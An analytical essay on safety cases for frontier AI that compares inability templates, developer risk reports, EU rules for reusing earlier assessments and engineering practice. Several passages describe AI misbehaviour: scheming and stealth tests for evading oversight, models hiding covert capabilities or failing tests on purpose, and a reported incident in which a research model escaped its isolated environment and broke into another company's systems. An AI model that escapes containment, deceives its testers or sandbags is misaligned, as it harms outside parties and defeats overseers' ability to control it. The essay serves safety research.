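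Consistency is also a narrow measure of safety, because two reviewers can agree perfectly while both favouring a well-written but overpriced bid. Lee and colleagues define risk to also include security, privacy and fairness. They say they measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications, but they report figures only for inconsistency. The study tested whether an existing model could replace one reviewer without reducing agreement on synthetic tenders. It shows that a team can fill in the pattern for a model it already has, but not how well the pattern would work if the team had to write the argument before the model existed.

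### Stated assumptions and stopping conditions

| Document | Where the assumptions appear | When the argument stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability template | Attached to individual steps, along with ways they could fail | Scores reach a threshold, or monitoring finds a new danger that the revised case can't answer |
| Debate sketch | In a list at the start and in the four claims | A few errors could do unacceptable damage, or the error rate is no longer under control |
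| Anthropic's sketches | Separately for each method | The interpretability sketch has a definite rule for withdrawing the model |
| CSIRO-led patterns | Users must state their comparisons, limits and standards of evidence | Users must state which changes require a new assessment |

The cyber template is the easiest of these to challenge, because a reviewer can see which step would fail if a given assumption were false. But it has no threshold scores, and AISI doesn't say how close to a threshold is too close. Two developers could apply the template to the same model, set different thresholds and reach opposite conclusions. The interpretability sketch has a more definite stopping rule, but it is useful only if researchers can find the right features.

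Lee and colleagues leave most of these decisions to the user, which is reasonable for patterns meant to fit any AI system, but their own case study shows how easily a user can leave a gap. They warn that an AI system's owner may not control updates to a model that another company maintains, and the tender system depends on such a model. They recommend monitoring its consistency and fairness, but don't say what should happen when the model changes. If the claim covered only one version of the model, as in the car industry's draft rules for existing software, the government would have to repeat the comparison before using a new version of GPT-4o.

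## Prepared arguments applied to released AI models

Lee and colleagues filled in their pattern for one existing model. Frontier AI companies have now made safety arguments for several generations of their models, and their documents show which claims carried over from one model to the next.

### An inability argument about scheming

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used test results in an inability argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Of the 16 tests they wrote, five measure stealth, a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. The other eleven measure situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and the setting it runs in, and to act on the conclusions.

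Phuong and colleagues treat each ability as necessary for successful scheming. They conclude that a model that fails the tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use, though passing them doesn't show that a model would scheme. None of the frontier models they tested had a concerning level of either ability.

They already had those models when they published the argument. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, was a better trial because the tests and the argument came first. According to Google DeepMind's safety report on the model, it succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, but did about as well as its predecessor on stealth. The argument could still hold, since a scheming model would need both abilities. But it had lost some of its evidence within about six months,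 and anyone who still wanted to use it had to decide how many solved tests were too many after already seeing the scores.

### From inability to safeguards in biology

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", a stricter set of protections in the company's safety policy. The policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model, but after finishing its tests it could not do so for Opus 4. It could therefore no longer rely on an inability argument, even though no one had shown that the model had the ability. This is broadly what AISI's advice about scores near a threshold would suggest.

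Anthropic later divided the danger into two levels. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic had tested Claude Mythos Preview for the two levels separately in April 2026, and had also run trials to measure how much the model helped people with virology protocols.

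| Model | Inability claim that Anthropic still made | Protection against the remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | None at the level of basic technical training | Stricter protections, as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | It can't replace rare experts (CB-2), held "with some uncertainty" | Vetted users only; Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, has extra safeguards |
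| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | It can't replace rare experts (CB-2) | The expanded safeguards already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic still uses inability arguments, but now for a harder task, and relies on safeguards for the easier one. It also reused its reasoning about the harder task from one model to the next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 three weeks earlier. Anthropic made both judgements after testing, but for the second it already had an argument and a list of specific weaknesses to check.

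The tests behind an inability claim can also stop being informative as models improve. Anthropic is concerned that a model might automate AI research, and it claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examines this claim. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer reveal a missing ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job, or soon could with modest improvements in tools. People who use a model every day may well notice weaknesses that tests miss, but these employees have an interest in the answer, and the survey is hard for an outsider to repeat.

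For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show AI sustaining a doubling in the pace of development, and that outside testing supported this finding. This claim is closer to a threshold that a later model could fail.

### From inability to safeguards in cyber security

In the 2024 cyber inability template, a developer claims that its model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of an apprentice. By 2026, developers could no longer support this claim for the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, notes that Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. It is hard to see how a developer could argue that such a model would leave a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, below apprentice level, whatever threshold scores it chose.

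The UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped write the template, also tested the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reports continued improvement in capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic responded to its results by first giving the model only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic argued for this release after it knew what the model could do, and its argument depended on who would have the model and how they would use it.

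Epoch AI examines two abilities separately, because an attacker needs both:

- **Exploiting a known flaw.** Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.
- **Finding an unknown flaw.** The gain is unclear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

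No public, unsaturated test measured how well models find flaws in source code, so a developer that wanted to argue its model lacked this ability would have had no suitable score to cite. Some early comparisons also used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as its competitor GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's participants received a version that was much better at exploiting flaws. If a safety case for that version had cited the early results, its evidence would have been accurate only for the preliminary version.

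OpenAI tried to avoid waiting for test results. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. A developer that assumes a model will reach that level can start on the safeguards and their safety argument before training. If the model turns out weaker, the developer has lost only money and convenience. This works only if the assumption is pessimistic enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed the company's model Astra at "Critical", the level above "High". With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards before release.

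Safeguards also need fresh evidence for each model. Anthropic kept the cyber policy of Opus 5 for its successor, Opus 5.5, and judged the safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. It also temporarily widened the safety margin because of the new model's abilities. When testers removed the extra safeguards and ran Opus 5.5 as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. If Anthropic had assumed that refusals would carry over from Opus 5, it would have overestimated one layer of protection.

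### Two of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes arguments about misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Two of them are useful to compare: the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and the misalignment section of the *Risk Report* (August 2026), which mainly covers Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2". Anthropic wrote both after testing the models.

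As METR (2026) describes it, the February report considers eight pathways to harm, such as sabotage of safety research and a model that escapes and operates by itself. It makes four general claims that apply to all of them. The August report makes eight claims. This table matches the parts that correspond most closely:

| February 2026 | August 2026 | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models and with training gives reason to expect no dangerous misalignment | Similar reasons support the claim that unknown misalignment, if severe and pervasive, is very unlikely | Kept, but for a narrower conclusion |
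| Tests of the model's behaviour find no dangerous, coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts | The tests support the same narrower claim, and misalignment in particular contexts has a claim of its own | Kept and divided |
| The model is unable to undermine these tests, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Restated more broadly and moved to first place |
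| Separate assessments of each pathway | Separate assessments of each pathway | Kept |

Anthropic could reuse its experience with earlier models, but it had to repeat the behaviour tests and examine how it had trained the new models. The August report also claims that the expected harm from misalignment the company already knows about is low, which is a more modest claim than that there is none.

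Anthropic supports its claim about severe, pervasive misalignment with four judgements. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training designed to produce it, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the new models, and "unlikely" given the behaviour tests. From these it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". A conclusion can be stronger than any of its supports if each adds different information, but the first three all draw on the company's experience with training and may share the same mistakes.

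The behaviour tests can add a lot, provided that the model can't hide from them. Suppose, with invented figures, that experience with training leaves a 10% chance of severe misalignment, and that the tests would detect it in four cases out of five and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If the model is good enough at hiding that the tests would detect the problem in only one case out of five, the chance falls only to

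0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%

Much of the rest therefore depends on the claim about covert capabilities, which is an inability claim. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already questioned how much the corresponding tests of Mythos Preview could show. The writer did not consider the weakness critical yet, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

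The conclusion changed too. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview still rated the risk very low, although higher than for earlier models. In August, the company raised it to low, saying it had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved during cyber security tests. In the Nimrod safety case, by contrast, 30 years of fuel leaks did not change the conclusion.

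Another of the August claims is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. This matters because a filter can work perfectly in every test and still be switched off somewhere the safety case doesn't mention. The insulin pump argument needed a similar claim about its hazard log. A reviewer can now challenge Anthropic's claim directly, and there was already a reason to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic found after publishing a broader Risk Report in February. That report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Staff who checked a selection of conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic raised its February rating from very low to low and now thinks it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered.

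Outside reviewers have had limited access. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report and recommends its review of the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine whether its claims followed from the evidence it described but could not check that evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

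### Relying on the argument for an earlier model

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 without a new misalignment report for it. The system card relies on the overall assessment in the August report, which Anthropic had published before the model came out. Anthropic had planned for this kind of reuse since its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), which it wrote so that the analysis could apply to later models with similar abilities and risks. For that reason, the pilot report leaves out most evidence from after Opus 4's release. Its closing section gives the conditions for covering another model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

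The European Union has a more formal rule for developers who sign its voluntary code on general-purpose AI. The safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must first qualify as a reference. It must have been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, the developer must know enough about its design, behaviour and safeguards, and there must be no other good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

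1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run. The developer may disregard negligible differences, and minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

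The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it doesn't have to start again for each one. A model that qualifies can be exempt from independent outside evaluation. The developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety documents for that model, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

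The second condition is the easiest to check, but the result depends on which benchmarks are used. Epoch AI found that many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated. The two models looked similar on those tests, and the large gap in exploiting flaws appeared only on newer, harder ones. A developer using the older tests could have concluded in good faith that a much more dangerous model scored no higher than its reference model.

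For a model that is slightly better than its reference model, the exception for minor gains matters most. For example, Opus 5.5 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the system card. If Anthropic wanted to use Mythos 5.1 as the reference for Opus 5.5, it would need to argue that these gains were too small to increase the risk materially, and the code sets no numerical threshold for that.

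Under this rule, a developer writes the main argument before it has the new model's results and makes the comparison once it has them. The developer can't use the rule to approve a model that doesn't exist yet, but can find out in advance which results would let it reuse its earlier work.

### Safety cases for models still in training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training strengthens those that score well. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

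On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

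| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | What OpenAI knows by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring | Little that is final, since the model is still changing |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Results of tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor |
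| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event | Further safety tests, outside tests for the most capable models, and experience from internal use |

The order makes sense. OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The argument at that stage is therefore mainly about the barriers around the model, which the company can design and test in advance. Claims about the model's behaviour become more important later, when there are results to support them. A review before internal use also catches problems that a review before public release would miss, because staff may give the model access to the company's source code and internal systems.

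The strength a barrier needs depends on what it contains. In July 2026, during an internal cyber security test, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release got out of its isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Kelly's argument about memory protection in aircraft could cover programs that nobody had written yet, partly because those programs would not search for ways around the protection.

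OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems and now monitors nearly all use of its frontier models, which helped it detect a later, more limited failure of containment. After that failure, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added two independent barriers. It published the guidelines for training safety cases during the pause.

OpenAI would have to write the argument in these guidelines before knowing what the next stretch of training will produce, which is earlier than any other developer document discussed here requires. But these are only guidelines, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says that new complexity at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

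## Which parts of the engineering precedent carry over to AI

Aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries already use safety cases, and supporters of safety cases for AI often cite this as a precedent. Feakins and colleagues argue that it gives AI developers no support if they leave out the techniques those industries rely on. Habli and colleagues found very little reported reuse of argument patterns, especially between organisations, mainly because so few people publish their experiences. They regard the wider adoption of modular safety cases as an open question. These methods are sensible ideas for AI developers to borrow, but hardly anyone has measured their results.

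### A car sensor and an AI model compared

| | Accelerometer sold as an SEooC | AI model with a cyber inability template |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the assumptions? | The supplier, which built the sensor | The template's authors, then the developer |
| Who checks them? | The carmaker | Mostly the developer, plus any outsiders it lets in |
| Can people list and measure them? | Mostly: voltage, mounting, speed of warning | Partly: test scores, but not whether the list of attacks is complete |
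| Can unneeded functions stay inactive? | Usually, because they are separate pieces of code | Only indirectly, through refusals, filters and limits on access |
| Does the part stay fixed? | Yes, until the supplier issues a new version | The files can, but better tools can add to the model's abilities |

A carmaker has good reason to check a supplier's assumptions because it is responsible for the finished car, but an AI developer that releases its own model is checking its own assumptions. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their template, noting that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market. They suggest that outsiders validate the choice of tasks. That would bring AI closer to the car industry, but only if the outsiders could examine the model about as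 freely as a carmaker can examine a sensor. The reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have had much less access. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can check some conditions itself, such as which tools the model can use, but it can't check how well the developer tested the model.

A carmaker wants its airbags to work, so if the airbag's safety manual calls for a rigid mounting, its engineers will try to provide one. Someone planning to attack a power grid has no interest in following an AI developer's conditions, and may treat them as a list of things to try. Against malicious users, a developer can rely only on conditions it enforces itself. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have historically treated safety cases and security cases as separate fields, so the car industry's methods were never meant to protect against malicious users on their own.

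An engineer can measure a supply voltage with a meter, and a developer can measure how well apprentices do on a set of hacking exercises. The overall risk is much harder to measure. An illustrative sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is lower, a developer relying on observation alone would need about 30 million years of use without such an event. Engineers can often avoid this problem by measuring how often individual parts fail and combining the figures in a fault tree, but nobody can divide a model's abilities into parts this way. Goemans and colleagues instead use a qualitative limit, which they consider more honest.

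A carmaker can leave an unneeded function switched off because it is a separate piece of code, but a model's ability to find software flaws is not separate from the rest of the model. The same skill helps a programmer fix a flaw or a criminal exploit it. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about knowledge of weapons, which a model gets from training data too large for developers to remove the problem completely. Developers can still monitor and block requests, as carmakers monitor which functions run. But the carmaker guards against accidental calls to an unneeded function, while the developer must also stop people who keep trying new ways to get through.

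Version control carries over best. A developer can identify a model's files as exactly as the FAA identifies a software component, and limit the safety case to that version. However, better prompts and scaffolding can make an unchanged model more capable, whereas a better airbag controller doesn't make the accelerometer more accurate. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* therefore includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement from prompting and scaffolding, and for some further training. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This is like an engineering safety margin, but its size depends on a forecast of techniques that don't exist yet.

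### What supports a claim about an unknown model

By the time the accelerometer supplier issues a safety manual, it has tested the sensor, and only the car is still unknown. For one particular sensor *s*, the supplier claims that for every car *c*,

*A*(*c*) → *G*(*s*, *c*)

where *A*(*c*) means that the car meets the assumptions of use and *G*(*s*, *c*) means that the sensor works in it as promised. The supplier can support this claim by putting the sensor on a bench and varying the voltage, since the voltage is one of the few things about the car that matter to the sensor.

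Someone who writes a template before a model exists has nothing to put on the bench. The claim has to cover every model *m* that might come out of training and every setting *c* in which people might use it:

*T*(*m*) and *A*(*m*, *c*) → *S*(*m*, *c*)

Here *T*(*m*) means that the model gets the required test results, *A*(*m*, *c*) means that the assumptions about the model and its use hold, and *S*(*m*, *c*) means that the risk is acceptable. This is the most important difference between an SEooC and an AI template. A more careful list of assumptions about the setting doesn't remove it, because the model's own properties are still unknown.

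A defender of templates could reply that the author doesn't need to know the model. The template says only what would follow *if* a model got certain results, and a developer whose model gets different results can't use it. This is correct as logic. But a conditional claim can be false, and a developer who relies on a false one will reach a false conclusion from accurate test results. Each conditional therefore needs its own support, and some have much better support than others:

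| Conditional | Support | Does the support extend to a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| If an attack is not conventional, it is novel | Definition | Yes |
| If 300 independent tests find no failures, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence | Arithmetic | Yes |
| If the model has no network connection, it can't attack a distant computer | The design of the barrier, and attempts to get through it | Until a model is better than the testers at getting through |
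| If fine-tuning doesn't bring out an ability, the model doesn't have it | Experiments on earlier models | Uncertain |
| If the model can't solve the exercises, it can't help a real attacker | Tests on people and earlier models | Uncertain |

The last conditional relies on what Goemans and colleagues call substitution, in which a claim about one thing stands in for a claim about something similar. The conditional is equivalent to saying that any model able to help a real attacker would solve the exercises. Testing this requires subjects who definitely have that ability, such as human professionals. If many of them can't solve the exercises, the exercises are a poor substitute for real attacks. But a model may have an uneven mix of skills unlike any professional's, so the professionals' success wouldn't be enough to confirm the claim.

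The ideal test subject would be a model that already has the dangerous ability. For a new ability, no such model exists until some developer has crossed the capability threshold that the template is supposed to guard. Developers can then give that model the old exercises. If it clearly helps attackers but can't solve some of the exercises, failing those was never good evidence of inability, and the next template should leave them out. Templates can improve this way from one generation of models to the next, but the correction comes too late for the first dangerous model.

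Goemans and colleagues mention that developers could get possible support earlier by testing how well people can predict a model's results in conditions nobody has tried. If forecasters who have seen only the exercise scores can predict performance in more realistic trials, developers have some reason to trust the link between the two. However, the forecasters would still have learned that link from existing models.

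### An invented example with 60 attempts

Suppose a template permits an inability claim if the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate at a proxy task is below 5%. The task is to break into a practice copy of a power company's control system. The developer runs 60 independent attempts, and all fail.

If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

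1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The developer can therefore make the claim. If one attempt had succeeded, the bound would have been the solution of

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ + 60*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ = 0.05

which is about 7.7%, and the developer would have lost the claim.

This test is strict enough that a model with a true success rate of only 1% has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts, so a developer may think one success was bad luck and want to continue. If the next 33 attempts all fail, the usual calculation again gives a bound just under 5%. But adding attempts only after seeing a success gives the model a second chance to pass, so a model with a true success rate of exactly 5% would pass about 7.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% if the developer stopped at 60. A template can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts before anyone has seen a result, which is an advantage of writing the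 argument early.

The 4.9% figure depends on several assumptions that the 60 attempts do not test:

- **Elicitation.** The testers may have used poor prompts, or the model may have failed on purpose. If they forgot to connect the model to the practice system, they would also get 60 failures and a bound of 4.9%.
- **Tools.** An attacker may give the model better software to work with than the testers did.
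- **Later fine-tuning.** Someone may train the model further on examples of successful attacks.
- **Relevance.** The practice system may be harder to break into than a real one, or the threshold may be too generous. At a success rate of 4.9%, an attacker who can try 20 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The wheel loader has strong contracts, which must always hold, and weak contracts, which need to hold only in some settings. The same division helps to sort these conditions.

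| Condition | Contract | What it allows the developer to claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released model is the version that the testers used | Strong | The results apply to this model | Anyone with access to the files |
| The attempts were independent, and the testers fixed their number in advance | Strong | The bound is 4.9% | A reviewer with the test plan and logs |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Strong | The bound describes the model and not the testers' skill | A reviewer can look for mistakes but can't rule them all out |
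| A model that could help with the real attack would succeed at the task more than 5% of the time | Strong | Passing the test means that the model can't help | Nobody, fully; tests on people and earlier models help |
| Users have no better tools than the testers had | Weak | The results cover ordinary use without tests of other tools | The developer, if it controls the tools |
| Users can't fine-tune the model | Weak | The results cover the release without tests of fine-tuned versions | The developer, if it keeps control of the model's files |

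If the developer publishes the files, it can no longer rely on either weak contract, and its testers have to repeat the attempts with better tools and with fine-tuned versions of the model. Even if it keeps the files private, a claim that relies on restricting users is not a pure inability argument, because Goemans and colleagues define an inability argument as one that holds without any safeguards.

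The wheel loader contracts contained assumptions only about other components, so an integrator could always satisfy them by changing something else in the machine. An AI developer's customer can likewise satisfy assumptions about tools and fine-tuning by changing its own product. It can't do this for assumptions about elicitation or test relevance, because no change to the product can make up for a badly chosen test.

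### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, from York's safety research community, want AI developers to use safety cases but think developers are adopting them in the wrong way. Among other things, they object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators could turn safety arguments into hard standards. Safety cases came from regulation that sets a goal and leaves the developer to show how a particular system meets it, and fixed rules would remove that flexibility.

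This objection applies less to the cyber template, which Goemans and colleagues present as a proof of concept with significant uncertainties. Feakins and colleagues also see promise in an AI equivalent of the car industry's ASILs, and hope to work on argument patterns for language models themselves. So the disagreement is mostly about which parts of an argument to fix. In the 60-attempt example, the threshold and the number of attempts should be fixed, because a developer who has already seen the results is in a poor position to choose them. The list of possible attacks should stay open. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes a similar trade-off for regulators, who can enforce specific rules more consistently, though those rules may become outdated or leave gaps.

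Another objection is that many AI safety cases deal mainly with the decision to release a model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where a plane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. They think an AI developer should likewise base its safety case on its choices of training data and methods, and on what it does after release.

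Goemans and colleagues chose to focus on release, but they expect safety cases for more capable systems to inform decisions about starting or continuing training too. OpenAI's proposed guidelines now cover training runs. AI developers also have reason to rely more on tests than aircraft designers do, because they can't choose a model's abilities the way a designer chooses the thickness of a wing. Still, the objection identifies a gap in inability templates. A developer knows what it removed from the training data before it knows what the model can do. An argument written in advance could include that evidence, but the cyber template has no branch for it.

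Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the case into parts, such as the separate "pretraining safety case" that Hilton and colleagues propose. The stages of development affect one another, and a reviewer who sees only one may miss this. For example, the team that selects the training data might leave in dangerous material because it expects later training to teach the model to refuse, while the team responsible for refusals assumes the material is gone.

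Engineers do split safety cases, however, and modular safety cases have contracts and interaction modules to handle this kind of problem. Hawkins recommends another split, into a risk argument that covers the causes of each hazard, a confidence argument that gives reasons to trust the evidence, and an operational argument that covers the system in use. Marked links connect the three. In the insulin pump example, the claim that a dose limiter prevents an overdose belongs in the risk argument, while the competence of the laboratory that tested it belongs in the confidence argument. Hawkins finds that mixing risk and confidence arguments produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose track of the risk.

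The objection is therefore strongest against parts that have no explicit links. The cyber template lacks these links at the top, where it is one branch of a larger case that nobody has written. Goemans and colleagues say the full case must show that the separate risks add up to an acceptable total. If a model poses ten separate risks, each just below the limit for the whole system, the total could be almost ten times that limit.

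### Does writing a safety case bias its authors?

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that asking researchers to show that a model is safe makes them worse at judging whether it is. This objection would apply even to a well-organised safety case. The effect would be stronger at a company that intends to go ahead anyway and wants to look good. Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports that describe incidents, staff opinions, gaps in the evidence and the strongest arguments on both sides. These reports wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

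Greenblatt also gives a good counterargument. When evidence is sparse, a developer that has to write a safety case may be unable to finish it, which suggests that it should stop, whereas one that only has to report evidence of risk may find nothing compelling, which suggests that it can continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases. As a compromise, developers could include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. Greenblatt also wants them to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high level of safety.

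A commenter on the post said that calling the document a risk report would hardly make researchers more willing to write about extreme dangers. The two formats have since begun to merge, as Anthropic's risk reports contain structured arguments that the risk is low.

Joshua Clymer's experience was the opposite of what Greenblatt fears. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a collection of expert opinions, Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from making researchers think more clearly. Thinking about safety cases helped Clymer notice that a model may have faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. For example, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests, but would occur about 100 times in a million conversations. Even so, Clymer thinks risk reports are a better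 policy for now, because safety cases are more work and would restrict development more.

Greenblatt and Clymer both describe what they expect or have noticed themselves. Safety engineers have argued about the same problem for longer and have a little more evidence. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) wrote that researchers had shown that keeping confirmation bias out of a safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the choice of notation affects an argument's structure, and later cited it as some evidence that GSN encourages the bias.

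Others doubt that safety cases are special in this respect. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf don't have the same problem. A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that some companies submit the same material for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and under safety case rules, and that its writer sees no systematic bias in how assessors treat it. But this is one person's impression of assessors, whereas Greenblatt is worried about the people who write the argument, who could be biased even if every assessor were fair.

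The best evidence about safety case writers comes from BlackBerry QNX, a software company that prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company asked its engineers to argue that the system was *unsafe* and then tried to eliminate each argument. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that this uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others led to 13 formal requests to the certification body for time to fix them.

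One of the problems concerned a rule requiring programmers to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit a code change for review. Programmers had always said they followed the rule, and a random audit had supported this. But when asked whether they could recall anyone breaking it, some remembered that programmers who resubmitted a change after review did not always publish new results. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

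Hobbs worked for the company, and there was no comparison group, so some of the problems might have been found in 2018 anyway. But the same product had already passed six times, and Hobbs gives a plausible explanation for why the new question worked. The result supports Greenblatt's diagnosis, since people looking for supporting evidence missed contrary evidence. It also suggests that a company can correct much of this problem without giving up safety cases.

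Other engineers have proposed similar corrections. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording every serious doubt and how the writers resolved it, and describes a "countercase", a complete argument that the top claim is false. It considers outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but notes that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes a pattern that starts from analyses meant to find hazards. The people doing these analyses were not trying to show that the system was safe, so the pattern should reduce the bias, but only for hazards that the analysis finds.

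### The case for templates

Goemans and colleagues argue that AI developers already rely on inability arguments, usually without writing them down. Someone who reads only a list of test scores has to guess why the developer thinks the scores are low enough. A template makes each step of the argument explicit, along with its "defeaters", the specific ways that step could fail. Feakins and colleagues could criticise a specific claim in the cyber template because Goemans and colleagues had numbered it and drawn the evidence beneath it.

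Lee and colleagues add that without a shared structure, two companies may both call their models "robust" and mean quite different things. Templates also save some of the work of organising and documenting a safety case. This might be relevant to Clymer's view that companies could already write comprehensive safety cases for AI, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth.

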